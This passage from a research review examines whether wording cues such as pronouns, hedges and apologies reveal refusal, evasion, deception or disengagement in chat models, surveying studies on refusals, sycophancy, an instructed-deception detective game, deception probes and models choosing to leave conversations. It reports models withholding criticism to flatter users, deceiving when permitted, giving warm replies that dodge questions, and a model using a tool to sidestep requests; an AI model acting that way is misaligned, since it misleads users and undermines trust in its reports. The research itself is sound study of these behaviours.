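| Model | Requests refused, of 200 | Apologised | Criticised the request | Offered other help | Gave other help |
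|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 157 | 94% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 176 | 40% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 175 | 4% | 61% | 85% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 169 | 40% | 88% | 76% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 159 | 0% | 78% | 56% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 | 0% | 11% | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 126 | 61% | 72% | 52% | 45% |

GPT-5.3 refused these requests more often than GPT-4o but, unlike GPT-4o, rarely apologised. A program built in 2024 to detect GPT-4o's refusals by looking for "sorry" and similar words would find about 148 refusals by GPT-4o and about 7 by GPT-5.3. A researcher relying on it would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models had almost stopped refusing.

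Apologies are also an unreliable sign of concern for the user. A program that relied on them would rate GPT-5.3 as far colder than GPT-4o, although GPT-5.3 was about twenty times as likely to offer other help. GPT-5.3 was also much more likely to tell users that their request was wrong. Whether it treated users better or worse overall is a matter of judgement, and the apology rate doesn't help to settle it.

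GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and nearly three-quarters of these unexplained refusals were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." An apology that stays the same whatever the user asks is weak evidence of regret, and we can't use it to infer the model's stance toward any particular user.

The decline isn't universal either. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, never apologised, while Qwen3-32B, from 2025, did so in most of its refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned its role or its nature as an AI in 68% of refusals, and no other model did so in more than about 10%. A researcher would therefore have to recalibrate a marker of refusal for each company as well as for each year.

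These habits are at least stable within a release. When Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the test on 13 of the models with a partly different set of requests, they found almost the same pattern of features across models (rank correlation 0.977). The wording of a refusal may be a good clue to which model wrote it, but it is much less useful for telling how one conversation differs from another.

Developers also decide some of this wording openly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains sample refusals, some with "Sorry" and some without. In one example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to get an insurance claim approved faster. The approved reply says, "Sorry, I can't help with that," and offers help with appealing the insurer's decision. The document marks the same apology alone as a violation, but it approves a bare refusal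 for someone who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI seems to care much more about what follows the apology than about whether the model apologizes.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a new ChatGPT model, shows how fast such choices change. The company had heard complaints that the previous version sounded preachy and made assumptions about users' feelings, so it cut back on caveats and moralising introductions. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the older model opened with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", and the newer one with "A lot of people struggle with dating in San Francisco". The second opening would score as more distant on a count of "you", but OpenAI presents it as an improvement because it doesn't presume the user feels broken.

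Sympathetic wording can work as an accusation. One request in the refusal study was for a tutorial on paralysing someone with a knife. Claude Sonnet 3.7 apologised, refused, and urged the user to see a mental health professional "if you're experiencing thoughts about harming others". The coding scheme counts this as solidarity, and the wording fits, since it addresses the user directly and expresses concern. But it also suggests that the user may be dangerous, which few people would call friendly, though it may be reasonable given the request.

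### Replies that neither answer nor refuse

Open refusals are easy to spot without counting markers. A probe would be more useful for replies that seem cooperative but don't answer the user's question.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found many replies of roughly this kind. They asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, and separated flat refusals from what they called deflections. A deflection may offer plenty of sympathy, general information and alternatives, but the user still can't do what they asked about. The models gave usable help in only 24.6% of these cases.

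Deflection is a wider category than evasion, because a reply that openly declines and then suggests a lawyer can count as deflection. But the study shows that raters can recognise deflection from a reply's content. Two reviewers labelled 200 replies as help, deflection or flat refusal, and both agreed closely with the LLM judge (kappas of 0.89 and 0.93). Agreement was much lower (0.59 and 0.51) on the apparently harder question of whether a reply showed serious consideration of the user's reason for breaking the rule. The judge said it did more often than the reviewers.

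Before calling a reply evasive, we should also know whether the model had an answer to give. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) approached this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* by having seven models assess the same posts twice. The set included 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly, and 400 posts that stated an unpopular opinion. The models first commented on each post as the work of an unnamed third party, then replied to it as a message from the user. In further runs, the researchers told the models that the user had recently been in one of seven moods, such as lonely, angry or optimistic.

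The models were less critical of users than of third parties. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had judged that a third-party narrator behaved badly in a conflict, it left out the criticism 27.7% of the time if the narrator was instead the user. The figure was 46.3% for Llama 3.3, and the other five models fell in between. Some of this gap may come from the instructions, because the third-party version asked for comments on the narrator's actions, while the user's message contained only the post.

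The comparison between moods is cleaner because only the information about how the user feels changes. Mentioning that the user was lonely made models drop their criticism 12.9 percentage points more often on average, while mentioning joy had a smaller effect of 7.8 points.

On the unpopular opinions, telling models about the user's mood mostly led them to stop taking a position. GPT-4o changed the most. When it was told that the user had been angry, the share of its disagreements that turned into no position rose by 63 percentage points. GPT-4o had initially disagreed with only 9.6% of the posts, or about 38, so the change amounts to about 24 posts. Claude hardly changed on these opinions.

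Li, Menon and colleagues read the replies that took no position and found a pattern they call selective engagement, in which the model responds only to the least contested part of the post. In one case, a user accused political groups of hypocrisy and cited hostile online comments. Models replied that "online discussions can become heated", which is true and on topic but doesn't address whether anyone was being hypocritical. Other replies restated the user's opinion and called the issue complex, or turned to the user's feelings. GPT-5 sometimes asked an open-ended question instead.

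Not all of these replies are evasive. Someone who posts an opinion hasn't necessarily asked for a verdict on it, and someone in distress may prefer comfort to an argument. There is a stronger case for calling the replies to personal conflicts evasive, because the people who wrote those posts wanted a judgement, and the third-party version shows that the model could give one.

The wording of the replies to opinions is bad news for a probe based on hedges. Emotional support was strongest in the replies that took no position. Hedges were more common in replies that disagreed with the user, wholly or in part, than in replies that agreed. A program that treated hedging as evasion would therefore tend to flag replies that told the user something unwelcome, and a program that treated warmth as openness would tend to pass the ones that avoided the issue. (The results for words of certainty, such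 as "definitely", are no help. The researchers report in one passage that replies without a position were among those with the most, and in another that they had fewer.)

Models also hedged more when told the user's mood, in 35 of 49 combinations of model and mood. A rise in hedging could therefore result from telling the model that the user is sad, even if its answer stays the same.

### Hedges that leave the answer unchanged

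Hedges can also accompany an answer that is more definite than the evidence allows. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 prompts about social situations that nobody could interpret with confidence from the description. In one, a woman laughed at everything the user said all evening, then left without mentioning seeing the user again. In another, a supervisor had been cold in two meetings for no obvious reason. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each replied to all 24 prompts.

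Of the 72 replies, 63 used words such as "maybe" or "it seems" but still built the answer around one interpretation. Claude did this most often, in 22 of its 24 replies. Only 9 replies left the situation properly open. Gemini's reply about the woman who laughed concluded that there was "a strong possibility she's interested in seeing you again".

Deleting a hedge can show whether it affects the content of a reply. "Perhaps she was just tired, so I'd probably text her tomorrow" becomes "She was just tired, so text her tomorrow". The explanation and advice stay the same, so the hedges mainly affect the manner. In "Perhaps she was tired, or perhaps she isn't interested, and you can't tell from one evening", the uncertainty is part of the answer, and deleting it would leave two contradictory claims. A word count includes the hedges in both replies, even though only the second reply leaves the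 matter open.

The figure of 63 is probably too high. One researcher did the coding, with no measure of agreement with a second coder. The standard for leaving a situation open was also strict, because any advice that assumed a particular reading disqualified the reply. When a user wondered whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, Gemini leaned toward one explanation and then recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation". This counted as settling the matter too early, but talking to the friend is sensible advice under either explanation. A narrower code, for replies that settled on a single account of what had happened, applied to 29 of 72.

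Even the lower figure counts against reading hedges as a refusal to commit. These users asked what somebody meant, and many of the hedged replies answered the question, if anything too readily.

### Dismissing the user's view

Some language dismisses a user without any distancing pronoun or hedge. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that looks for it directly. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic asked about from five political angles. An LLM judge scores every reply for five separate faults:

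- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, for instance by putting the user's own phrase in scare quotes
- amplifying the user's slant with charged language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing a political question without good reason

Word counts miss scare quotes. If a user asks about border security and the reply puts "border security" in quotation marks, the two words are the same, but the reply implies that the user's term is bogus, even if the rest of the wording is friendly.

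OpenAI tested four of its models and found that they rarely dismissed the user or refused. Their most common faults were giving personal opinions, covering an issue one-sidedly and amplifying the user's slant. GPT-5 thinking was both the judge and one of the models tested, so its favourable score for the GPT-5 models needs some caution.

The developer's rule against personal opinions also affects the model's pronouns. A model that follows it will write "opponents argue that the tax is unfair" instead of "I think the tax is unfair". A psychologist might read this switch from a first-person hedge to one that attributes the claim to others as the speaker backing away from the topic, but here the developer asked for it. The answer isn't evasive if the user wanted to know the arguments, though it might be if the user had asked for the model's own view.

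### A warm reply that avoids the question

A model can reply warmly without answering the question, as in this invented exchange. The user with the broken server restarts it on the model's advice, then asks whether the restart deleted their unsaved changes. The model replies, "You've been so patient, and you were right to check. You know this server better than anyone, and we will get it running perfectly together."

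This reply has 25 words, four of which are "you" or "we" (counting "you've"). That is 16 per 100, slightly more than in the friendly reply from the first section. It also contains a promise to work with the user and has no hedges or passives, so it is close by every marker of addressee distance. But it covers only the parts of the message that are easy to be nice about and doesn't answer the user's question about whether the changes are gone.

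Suppose the model had instead written, "Any unsaved changes were probably lost in the restart." This reply has no "you" or "we", hedges with "probably", and doesn't say who caused the loss. Because the model had suggested the restart, an unkind reader might think the omission avoids blame. Counting these markers would rate this reply as the more evasive of the two, even though it is the only one that answers the question.

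Researchers therefore have to judge relevance separately from tone. Before reading the reply, they can write down what would count as an answer, in this case a statement of whether the changes survived. One rater checks the reply only for that, and another rates its warmth. If the model has no way to check what happened to the changes, a reply to that effect also counts as an answer.

The rater also has to watch for evasive replies that are full of information. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates flawed conversations to test LLM judges, defines evasion as a reply that "looks thorough and knowledgeable" but doesn't give users what they asked for. Such a reply might give an exact number for a minor result but omit the main one. A rater would suspect a vague reply to the user with the server, but might not suspect three accurate paragraphs on how operating systems write files to disk, even if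 they didn't address the missing changes.

Programs can do some of this checking, but imperfectly. In a 2026 competition, teams built systems to classify answers in interviews with US presidents as clear replies, ambivalent or clear non-replies. According to *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), the best of 41 entries reached an average F1 of 0.89 across the three categories, and the median was 0.72. Naming the kind of evasion was harder. The combination of language models in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) scored 0.80 on the three categories but only 0.59 on nine finer ones.

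A system that works on politicians may do better or worse on a chat model, but its mistakes are still instructive. In one example from *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a politician said "I'm not going to go into that" and then complained that the interviewer was trying to assign blame. The program classed this open refusal as ambivalent, possibly because the complaint sounded like part of an answer.

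## Experiments that assign a deceptive role, vary the user's tone or offer an exit

Experiments can show why one model hedges more than another, whereas a survey of ordinary replies usually shows only that it does. This is because the researcher sets the conditions in advance, for instance by permitting one copy of a model to deceive or by making one user ruder than another. The researcher can also offer the model a way out of the conversation, then compare its wording with whether it chooses to leave.

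### A detective game with one deceptive agent

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) built a detective game that visitors to a science festival played in Italian over three days. The player questions two chat agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, about an incident and then shuts one off. One agent, chosen at random, is instructed to tell the truth, and the other is allowed to deceive. Each answers up to four questions and can't see the other's conversation.

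The game has three scenarios. In one, somebody has sent an insulting email from the festival's account. In another, a university chatbot has stolen bank passwords and shopped for computer hardware. In the third, a supervillain is posing as a superhero.

Players finished 415 of 467 games and identified the deceptive agent in 235 of the finished games (56.6%), slightly better than guessing. Their methods didn't help much. In 65% of games, they asked both agents much the same questions. In 37%, they accused an agent outright. They were right in 50.6% of those games, compared with 60.2% of the rest, though this difference could be due to chance.

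Candussio and colleagues then counted features of the agents' 2,269 answers. (The paper also gives a total of 1,876, but only the larger number fits its average of 5.5 questions per game.)

| Feature | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Hedges per answer | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Question marks per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |
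| Ellipses per answer | 0.004 | 0.024 |

The deceptive agent hedged more, wrote slightly less and asked the player three times as many questions. The difference in ellipses was not statistically significant. Human liars also tend to say less, but unlike the agent, they used slightly fewer tentative words than truth-tellers in Hauch's review.

The researchers fed these counts to a logistic regression, which turns several measurements into one probability. For each game, its inputs were both agents' averages and the differences between them. It picked the deceptive agent in 75.6% of the games it hadn't trained on. The difference in question marks carried the most weight, followed by hedges, ellipses and length.

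The program had a large advantage over the players because it was trained on about 330 other games, labeled to show which agent was deceptive. Most players presumably had no such practice. A cruder rule, which always picks the agent that writes less, was right 60.8% of the time, but the difference from the players' 56.6% is too small to support a strong conclusion.

### How much came from the instructions

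The result is still the best evidence so far that simple word counts can detect a condition the researcher set, though it is less clear that this condition was deception.

In each scenario, Candussio and colleagues instructed the deceptive agent to change the subject if the player asked about the crucial moment. In the email scenario, it was to "divert without giving a direct answer" when asked how it sent the email. Asking a question back is an easy way to divert a detective, so the strongest marker may partly reflect the agent following this instruction. They instructed the truthful agent never to withhold information on purpose and to explain any omission. These two sets of instructions would probably produce different answers even if neither agent lied.

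Each agent also got a single label for all its answers. The deceptive agent could lie but didn't have to, and nobody marked which of its answers were false. The hedges might have been in its lies, or in true answers that it gave cautiously because the detective could expose it.

The list of hedges also has problems. Its 19 Italian expressions include *forse* ("perhaps") and *credo* ("I believe"), but also *non ricordo* ("I don't remember"), which in an interrogation is more a way of not answering than a hedge. The list also includes *non ricordo esattamente* ("I don't remember exactly"), which presumably counts twice because it contains the shorter phrase. The program searches for strings of letters, so it also finds *penso* ("I think") inside *in compenso* ("on the other hand"). These errors probably affect both agents, but they make the hedge figures hard to compare with those from other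 studies.

Candussio and colleagues didn't count pronouns, which would have been awkward because Italian speakers usually leave out "I" and let the verb ending show who is speaking, as in *penso* ("I think").

Their significance tests treat each answer as independent, although answers from the same game share a player, a scenario and an agent. The researchers acknowledge this, and it doesn't affect the 75.6%, because the program made one prediction per game. The training and test games used the same three scenarios and instructions, which is a bigger worry for that figure because the program may have learned how GPT-4.1 plays these particular parts. A stricter test would train the program on two scenarios and test it on the third. Testing it on a different model would be stricter still.

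Choosing between two agents is also easier than judging one. Suppose that a score separates deceptive from truthful agents by *d* standard deviations. With the same bell curves as for the human cues to lying, it judges a share Φ(d / 2) of single agents correctly, but it does better on pairs:

Choosing the deceptive agent from a pair = Φ(d / √2)

An accuracy of 75.6% on pairs implies a *d* of about 0.98, and therefore an accuracy of about 69% on single agents. The 69% is probably too high for someone talking to one chatbot, who has no truthful agent to compare it with. Most players asked both agents similar questions, so comparing the two removed much of the variation that comes from the question. The 69% also assumes that half of all agents are deceptive.

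### Deception without an instruction

A model that misleads a real user usually does so without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared this spontaneous deception with instructed deception in Llama 3.1 70B, a fairly large open model. In both versions, the model received a scenario, a fact and a question about that fact. In the instructed version, it also received instructions to be honest, to invent something or to leave something out. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave it a reason to mislead, and an LLM judge sorted its replies into honest and deceptive ones.

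Luikham measured the model's internal activity, not its wording. In each version, this activity differed between deceptive and honest replies along a characteristic direction, and the two directions partly overlapped. Their cosine was 0.52 for invention and 0.44 for omission, where 1 would mean identical directions and chance would give about 0.01. Subtracting the instructed direction while the model wrote made about 97% of its spontaneous inventions honest, compared with 35% for random directions, though the sample of inventions was small.

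So instructed deception has something in common with the spontaneous kind, but detectors trained on it didn't transfer perfectly. A detector trained on spontaneous deception reached 98% accuracy on instructed replies. The best detector trained on instructed deception reached 89% on spontaneous replies, compared with 93% for one trained on spontaneous deception. Detectors trained on instructed examples mostly failed to identify the type of spontaneous deception, correctly labelling 16% of the inventions and 39% of the omissions.

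Applying RogueAI's word counts to an ordinary chatbot requires the harder transfer, from instructed to spontaneous deception. Word counts also contain less information than a detector can use when it has access to the whole network.

The two kinds of deception may also differ in what the model does. Without an instruction, Llama rarely made things up. The judge gave it an average fabrication score of 6.2 out of 100 in scenarios that tempted it to invent something, and an average omission score of 49.7 in scenarios that tempted it to leave something out. The omission score is probably too high, because the judge sometimes penalised a reply merely for not repeating every detail. A model that leaves something out doesn't need to ask questions back or claim a bad memory. If a restart has wiped the user's unsaved changes, the model can describe the healthy server at length, in confident sentences,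 without mentioning the lost changes.

The question marks that best distinguished deceptive from honest answers in RogueAI may therefore be rare in spontaneous deception. Hedges could be either more or less common. A fairly easy way to test this would be to rerun the game with the same guilty backstories and shutdown threat, but without the permission to deceive or the instruction to divert. Raters would label each answer as honest, invented or incomplete before anyone counted question marks and hedges.

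### Impatient users

People tend to withdraw from someone who is rude to them. If chat models did the same and their wording showed it, a researcher could make the user's messages ruder and see the model's pronouns, hedges and distancing language change.

Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, ran a mild version of this experiment on eight models that take speech as input. They used a language model to rewrite 353 tasks so that the user sounded impatient but not insulting or threatening. One rewritten request includes "Don't skip that format or I'll have to repeat myself." A speech program then read the neutral and impatient versions aloud, each in both a neutral and a frustrated voice.

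When asked separately to judge the speaker's tone, the models labelled 40% to 75% of the impatiently worded clips as frustrated, even when the voice was neutral. But the impatience had little effect on their accuracy on the tasks. For 89 tasks with replies long enough for style to vary, Luo and colleagues also counted the words and searched for conciliatory phrases such as "sorry", "I understand" and "happy to help". None of the eight models changed detectably on either measure.

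With only 89 tasks, the experiment could have missed a moderate change. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of replies with a conciliatory phrase rose from 2.3% to 9.0%, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about 12 percentage points. The researchers didn't count pronouns or hedges. The tasks tested whether a model follows instructions, such as dividing a text into four labelled sections, so a good assistant had little reason to discuss the user's mood. In the study by Li, Menon and colleagues, models did tend to hedge more when they learned that the user was lonely or angry, but those users had written about personal conflicts and unpopular opinions.

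Seven of the eight models were about as accurate with the frustrated voice as with the neutral one. This isn't good evidence of patience, because when the wording was neutral, the models labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in at most 3.1% of clips. Human listeners judged the voices correctly about 65% of the time. A researcher who insults a model and finds that its pronouns stay the same would likewise need to check whether the model recognized the insult.

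### Asking a model whether it would go on

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether it wants to engage with a user, instead of looking for signs of disengagement. In *Stated Preference for Interaction and Continued Engagement (SPICE)*, Rost, Figlia and Wallraff (2025) showed four small open models 30 short conversations between a user and an assistant. They then asked, "Would you like to repeat interactions with this user's behaviour?" and required a yes or a no.

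The researchers had written ten of the conversations with a friendly user, ten with an abusive one and ten with a user whose attitude was unclear. In one friendly conversation, the user learns that the capital of Canada is Ottawa and thanks the assistant for the reminder. In an abusive one, the assistant translates "I love you" into French and the user calls the result pathetic.

| User | Answers of "yes" | Range across the four models |
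|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 97.5% | 95–100% |
| Unclear | 60.4% | 47.5–75% |
| Abusive | 17.9% | 0–42.5% |

There were 480 trials, but each conversation appeared 16 times, once for each model in each of four formats. The 470 usable answers were therefore worth about 55 independent ones, after dividing by 8.555, the researchers' estimate of the effect of this repetition. The differences between the three kinds of user were still far too large to be chance.

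Rost and colleagues argue that asking a model whether it would want to repeat a conversation measures something other than whether it recognises abuse. In 21 trials, a model failed to call an abusive user abusive, and in 17 of those it still said it wouldn't want to repeat the experience. That is suggestive, but the answers to their third question, whether the assistant had done an adequate job, point to a simpler explanation. The models usually said yes after friendly conversations but almost always said no after abusive ones, even though the assistant's translation of "I love you" as "Je t'aime" was correct. The models may have formed one impression of each conversation, good or bad, and answered every question to match it.

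Answers about the unclear conversations depended heavily on presentation. When the conversation appeared as a single block of text, 87.5% of the answers were "yes", but adding an introduction that mentioned a scientific study cut this to 27.8%. When the same material appeared as a series of chat turns, the introduction made little difference (64.1% without it and 59.0% with it). Since one sentence about a study could reverse most of the answers in the single-block format, they are an unreliable measure of how a model is disposed towards an ambiguous user.

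SPICE can't test the word counts either, because the researchers wrote the assistant's side of every conversation and the models answered only yes or no.

### Letting a model leave

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models a way to act on such a preference. They called leaving a conversation "bailing" and tried three ways of offering it:

- a tool that the model could call at any time
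- a fixed string, SWITCHCONVERSATION, that the model could write
- a message after each reply, presented as a well-being check, which asked the model to choose between staying and leaving, and which the researchers afterwards deleted from the conversation

None of these ended the conversation. The researchers offered the models a chance to "switch to a new interaction" with a clean slate, but told them that their choice wouldn't affect the present conversation. The choice was therefore closer to SPICE's yes-or-no answer than to actually leaving.

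Three open models continued real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and left between 0.28% and 32% of them, depending on the model and the method. Ensign and colleagues think the true range is closer to 0.06% to 7%.

The well-being check sometimes confused the models. If a user had been asking for translations, a model might translate the check too, and so write the symbol that meant "leave". Of 8,319 apparent exits by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, 22% were mistakes of this or a similar kind.

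The other is that the models were continuing conversations in which ChatGPT had written the earlier replies. In a separate test, models were up to four times as likely to leave after a reply by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as after one of their own. GPT-4's replies in that test were mostly the same sentence, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." The researchers couldn't explain the effect, and that sentence can't fully explain it, because GPT-3.5's replies were varied and had a similar effect. The finding complicates any attempt to predict an exit from the words before it, because those words may help to cause the exit, even when another model wrote them.

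The models left conversations for many reasons besides abuse and harmful requests, including being told they were wrong, disgusting topics, and users who insisted on playing the assistant. Qwen sometimes left after a user had correctly pointed out its mistake, explaining that ending the conversation would keep the user from relying on bad information. Such explanations may be unreliable, but if this one is right, the exit was an attempt to protect the user rather than a sign of coldness.

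Leaving also differs from refusing, since models left up to 13% of the real conversations without having refused anything. For the tool and the string, this figure is an estimate, because a model that leaves may write nothing else, and then there is no reply to classify as a refusal. Ensign and colleagues made the estimate by measuring how often the model refused when it had no exit, then multiplying the chance of not refusing by the chance of leaving. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to talk a model out of refusing, made models refuse less and usually leave more. With some jailbreaks, an estimated 34% of harmful or otherwise difficult requests ended in an exit without a refusal, compared with 2% or less normally.

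### Preference or learned response

One can read these exits as preferences. Developers train models to refuse, but Ensign and colleagues point out that nobody had deliberately trained these models to leave, so their choices may show dispositions that training produced by accident. Rewording the offer affected how often the models left more than which kinds of conversation they left. The jailbreak results also fit this reading, because models that no longer refuse a request after a jailbreak still leave when offered an exit.

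On the other reading, the model responds to the offer in whatever way its training makes likely, without any underlying wish to leave. The well-being check mentioned feeling "disrespected, upset, uncomfortable", which is a strong hint about when leaving would be appropriate. Rewording a given method changed little, but switching methods substantially changed which requests a model left. One small model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, chose to leave 59% of a set of harmless conversations when the check mentioned leaving first and 11% when it mentioned staying first, a difference that is hard to describe as a preference about the conversations.

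The most telling evidence for the second reading comes from a control that went wrong. To test whether the mere presence of a tool changes how a model behaves, Ensign and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B one that only produced a random word. Qwen used it to avoid requests. In one case, its stated reason was that the tool would let it "sidestep the issue without giving any unwanted details". If the same tool had been labelled "leave the conversation", the researchers would have recorded an exit. At least some exits may therefore be refusals in which the model uses whatever tool is available to avoid answering.

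Qwen also didn't always interpret the exit correctly. Sometimes it called the leaving tool repeatedly, up to 15 times, then stopped and wrote the story the user had asked for. This could be a persistent wish to leave or a model stuck in a loop, and the record of tool calls is the same in both cases.

Ensign and colleagues reply, correctly, that people's preferences also shift with the wording of a question. A preference can also be learned, so the two readings are compatible. Leaving a conversation is a good sign of disengagement, whatever produced it, if the model leaves the same conversations when given a different exit method and puts less work into them when it has no exit. On present evidence, the methods agree too poorly for a single exit to be strong evidence of disengagement.

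### Exits in finished products

Some companies have let their chatbots end real conversations, as Microsoft did with Bing in 2023. Ensign and colleagues quote instructions that a user posted online, according to which Bing had to stop whenever it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". A separate program could also end a conversation, and users complained that conversations ended too often. Such exits mainly reflect Microsoft's caution and provide very little evidence about the model.

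Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that these two models could close a conversation in the company's chat apps. The user can't send more messages in a closed conversation but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic described the feature mainly as a precaution in case its models have welfare that matters, which it considers highly uncertain. In pre-release tests with simulated users, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations when it could, mostly after the user had persisted through several refusals.

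The finished feature is much more restricted than the exit offered in the tests. Claude may use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to. It must not end a conversation when somebody may be in immediate danger. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a reporter's attempt to provoke an exit, in which the model "just kept chatting and refused to hang up".

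With rules like these, staying is not evidence of engagement, because even a completely disengaged model might have instructions to remain. Instructions also affect the wording before an exit. According to Ensign and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 had to give an explicit warning before it used the exit feature. A warning will contain "you" and probably "I", so a researcher who counted pronouns in Claude's last messages would find a change that resulted from Anthropic's instructions.

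Since then, ending a conversation has also become a way to enforce a rule. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards its models, which took effect on 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* describes the ban as limited to extreme and repeated cases. Claude can close such conversations both in Anthropic's chat app and in Claude Code, its programming tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that ending the conversation is the main penalty. When Claude closes a conversation under this policy, it may be enforcing the rule, so the exit alone may not show that it wanted to leave.

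### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published study of whether a model's pronouns or hedges change before it leaves a conversation. Ensign and colleagues recorded exits but didn't analyse the wording before them. They list detecting exits with little compute as an open question, though they seem to have in mind a detector that reads the model's internal activity.

The experiment would be quite easy to run with their methods. It needs conversations of about ten turns in which the tested model wrote every reply, because another model's replies can make it leave more often. Some users should be friendly, some abusive, and some polite but persistent in pointing out mistakes. The user with the broken server could appear in all three versions, with the same problem and questions.

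The conversation shouldn't mention the exit while the model is writing its replies, because the offer might change its wording. After each turn, the researcher can copy the conversation and run the well-being check only on the copy, while the original continues without it. Repeating the check many times, with "stay" listed first in half of the cases, gives a probability of leaving at each turn. The researcher then counts "you", inclusive "we", hedges and agentless passives in all the replies, including those that contain none.

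Because the wording also varies at random, the researcher should have the model write, say, fifty replies at each turn and use the average rate of each marker.

If a model writes "we" less often in conversations it is more likely to leave, the obvious explanation is that rude users cause both. A model may write "we can read the log together" less often to somebody who has just called it useless, and may also be more likely to leave. The drop in "we" would then add no information beyond the insult itself. So the researcher should first predict the probability of leaving from the user's messages alone, and then check whether adding the markers improves the prediction. If it doesn't, measuring the user's rudeness would be simpler than counting markers.

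If the markers do help predict whether the model leaves, researchers still need to find out whether the wording influences that choice, because the model reads its earlier replies before it chooses. They can edit those replies to add or remove "we" and the hedges while keeping the advice the same, then run the check on the edited copies. If the probability of leaving changes, the wording is influencing the choice. If the probability stays the same, the wording is more likely to be a by-product of whatever makes the model leave, which is what a test for disengagement needs.

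The exit experiment also needs a control in which some copies of the model get a random-word tool instead, to show how often the model will use any tool to avoid a request. As a second measure of disengagement, other copies should get no exit but a task whose quality the researcher can check, such as finding every error in the server log. A model that would have left should find fewer errors than it does for a friendly user with the same log. If a low rate of "we" predicted both the exit and the missed errors, in several models and with several wordings of the offer, it would be the first good evidence that a pronoun can reveal disengagement in a chat model.

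## Comparing the words with measurements inside the model

The exit experiment would check a marker against something the model does. Researchers can also check it against a separate measurement of the state it is supposed to reveal. Several studies have tested whether a model hedges more when it is less sure of its answer, as it should if hedges reflect uncertainty. If pronouns reveal a persona, they should change when the network's activity shifts from one character to another. Nobody seems to have tested this, although the measurements already exist.

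### How sure is the model?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so one way to estimate its confidence in an answer is to multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. But the result depends on wording. "Woody Allen directed it" and "The director was Woody Allen" mean the same thing and split the probability between them, so each may get a low probability even when the model is certain of the fact.

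Repeated sampling avoids this problem. A researcher asks the model the same question several more times and checks how many of the new answers contradict the original claim:

Confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / all new answers)

Suppose the user with the broken server asks whether the restart deleted the unsaved changes, and the model says that it did. If three of ten new replies contradict this, the model's confidence in its claim is 0.7. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) matches such numbers to phrases, based on research into how people interpret those phrases. On its scale, 0.7 counts as "likely", so "your changes were probably lost" would accurately report the model's confidence.

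Repeated sampling only collects more text, so it doesn't measure anything inside the model. It scores consistency, which means a model that makes the same mistake ten times is rated fully confident. A model that usually dodges a question will also look surer of its answer than it is, because an evasive reply such as "You've been so patient, and you were right to check" doesn't contradict the first answer and is counted as agreement.

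### Do hedges follow confidence?

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared hedges with repeated sampling in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They allowed for models using hedges differently from people. For example, a model that said "perhaps" whenever it was 90% sure would mislead most readers, but someone who knew this pattern could still tell how sure it was.

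For each model and task, the researchers averaged the confidence of the sentences that contained a given hedge. They then tested how well this average predicted the model's confidence when it used the same hedge on new questions from the same task or on a different task. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category. The table shows results for five of the 13 models, and its last column excludes that category.

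| Model | Error, same task | Error, other tasks | Spread between hedges | Agreement in ranking across tasks | Agreement without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

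On new questions from the same task, the predictions were off by only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were worse on other tasks for all 13 models, and GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

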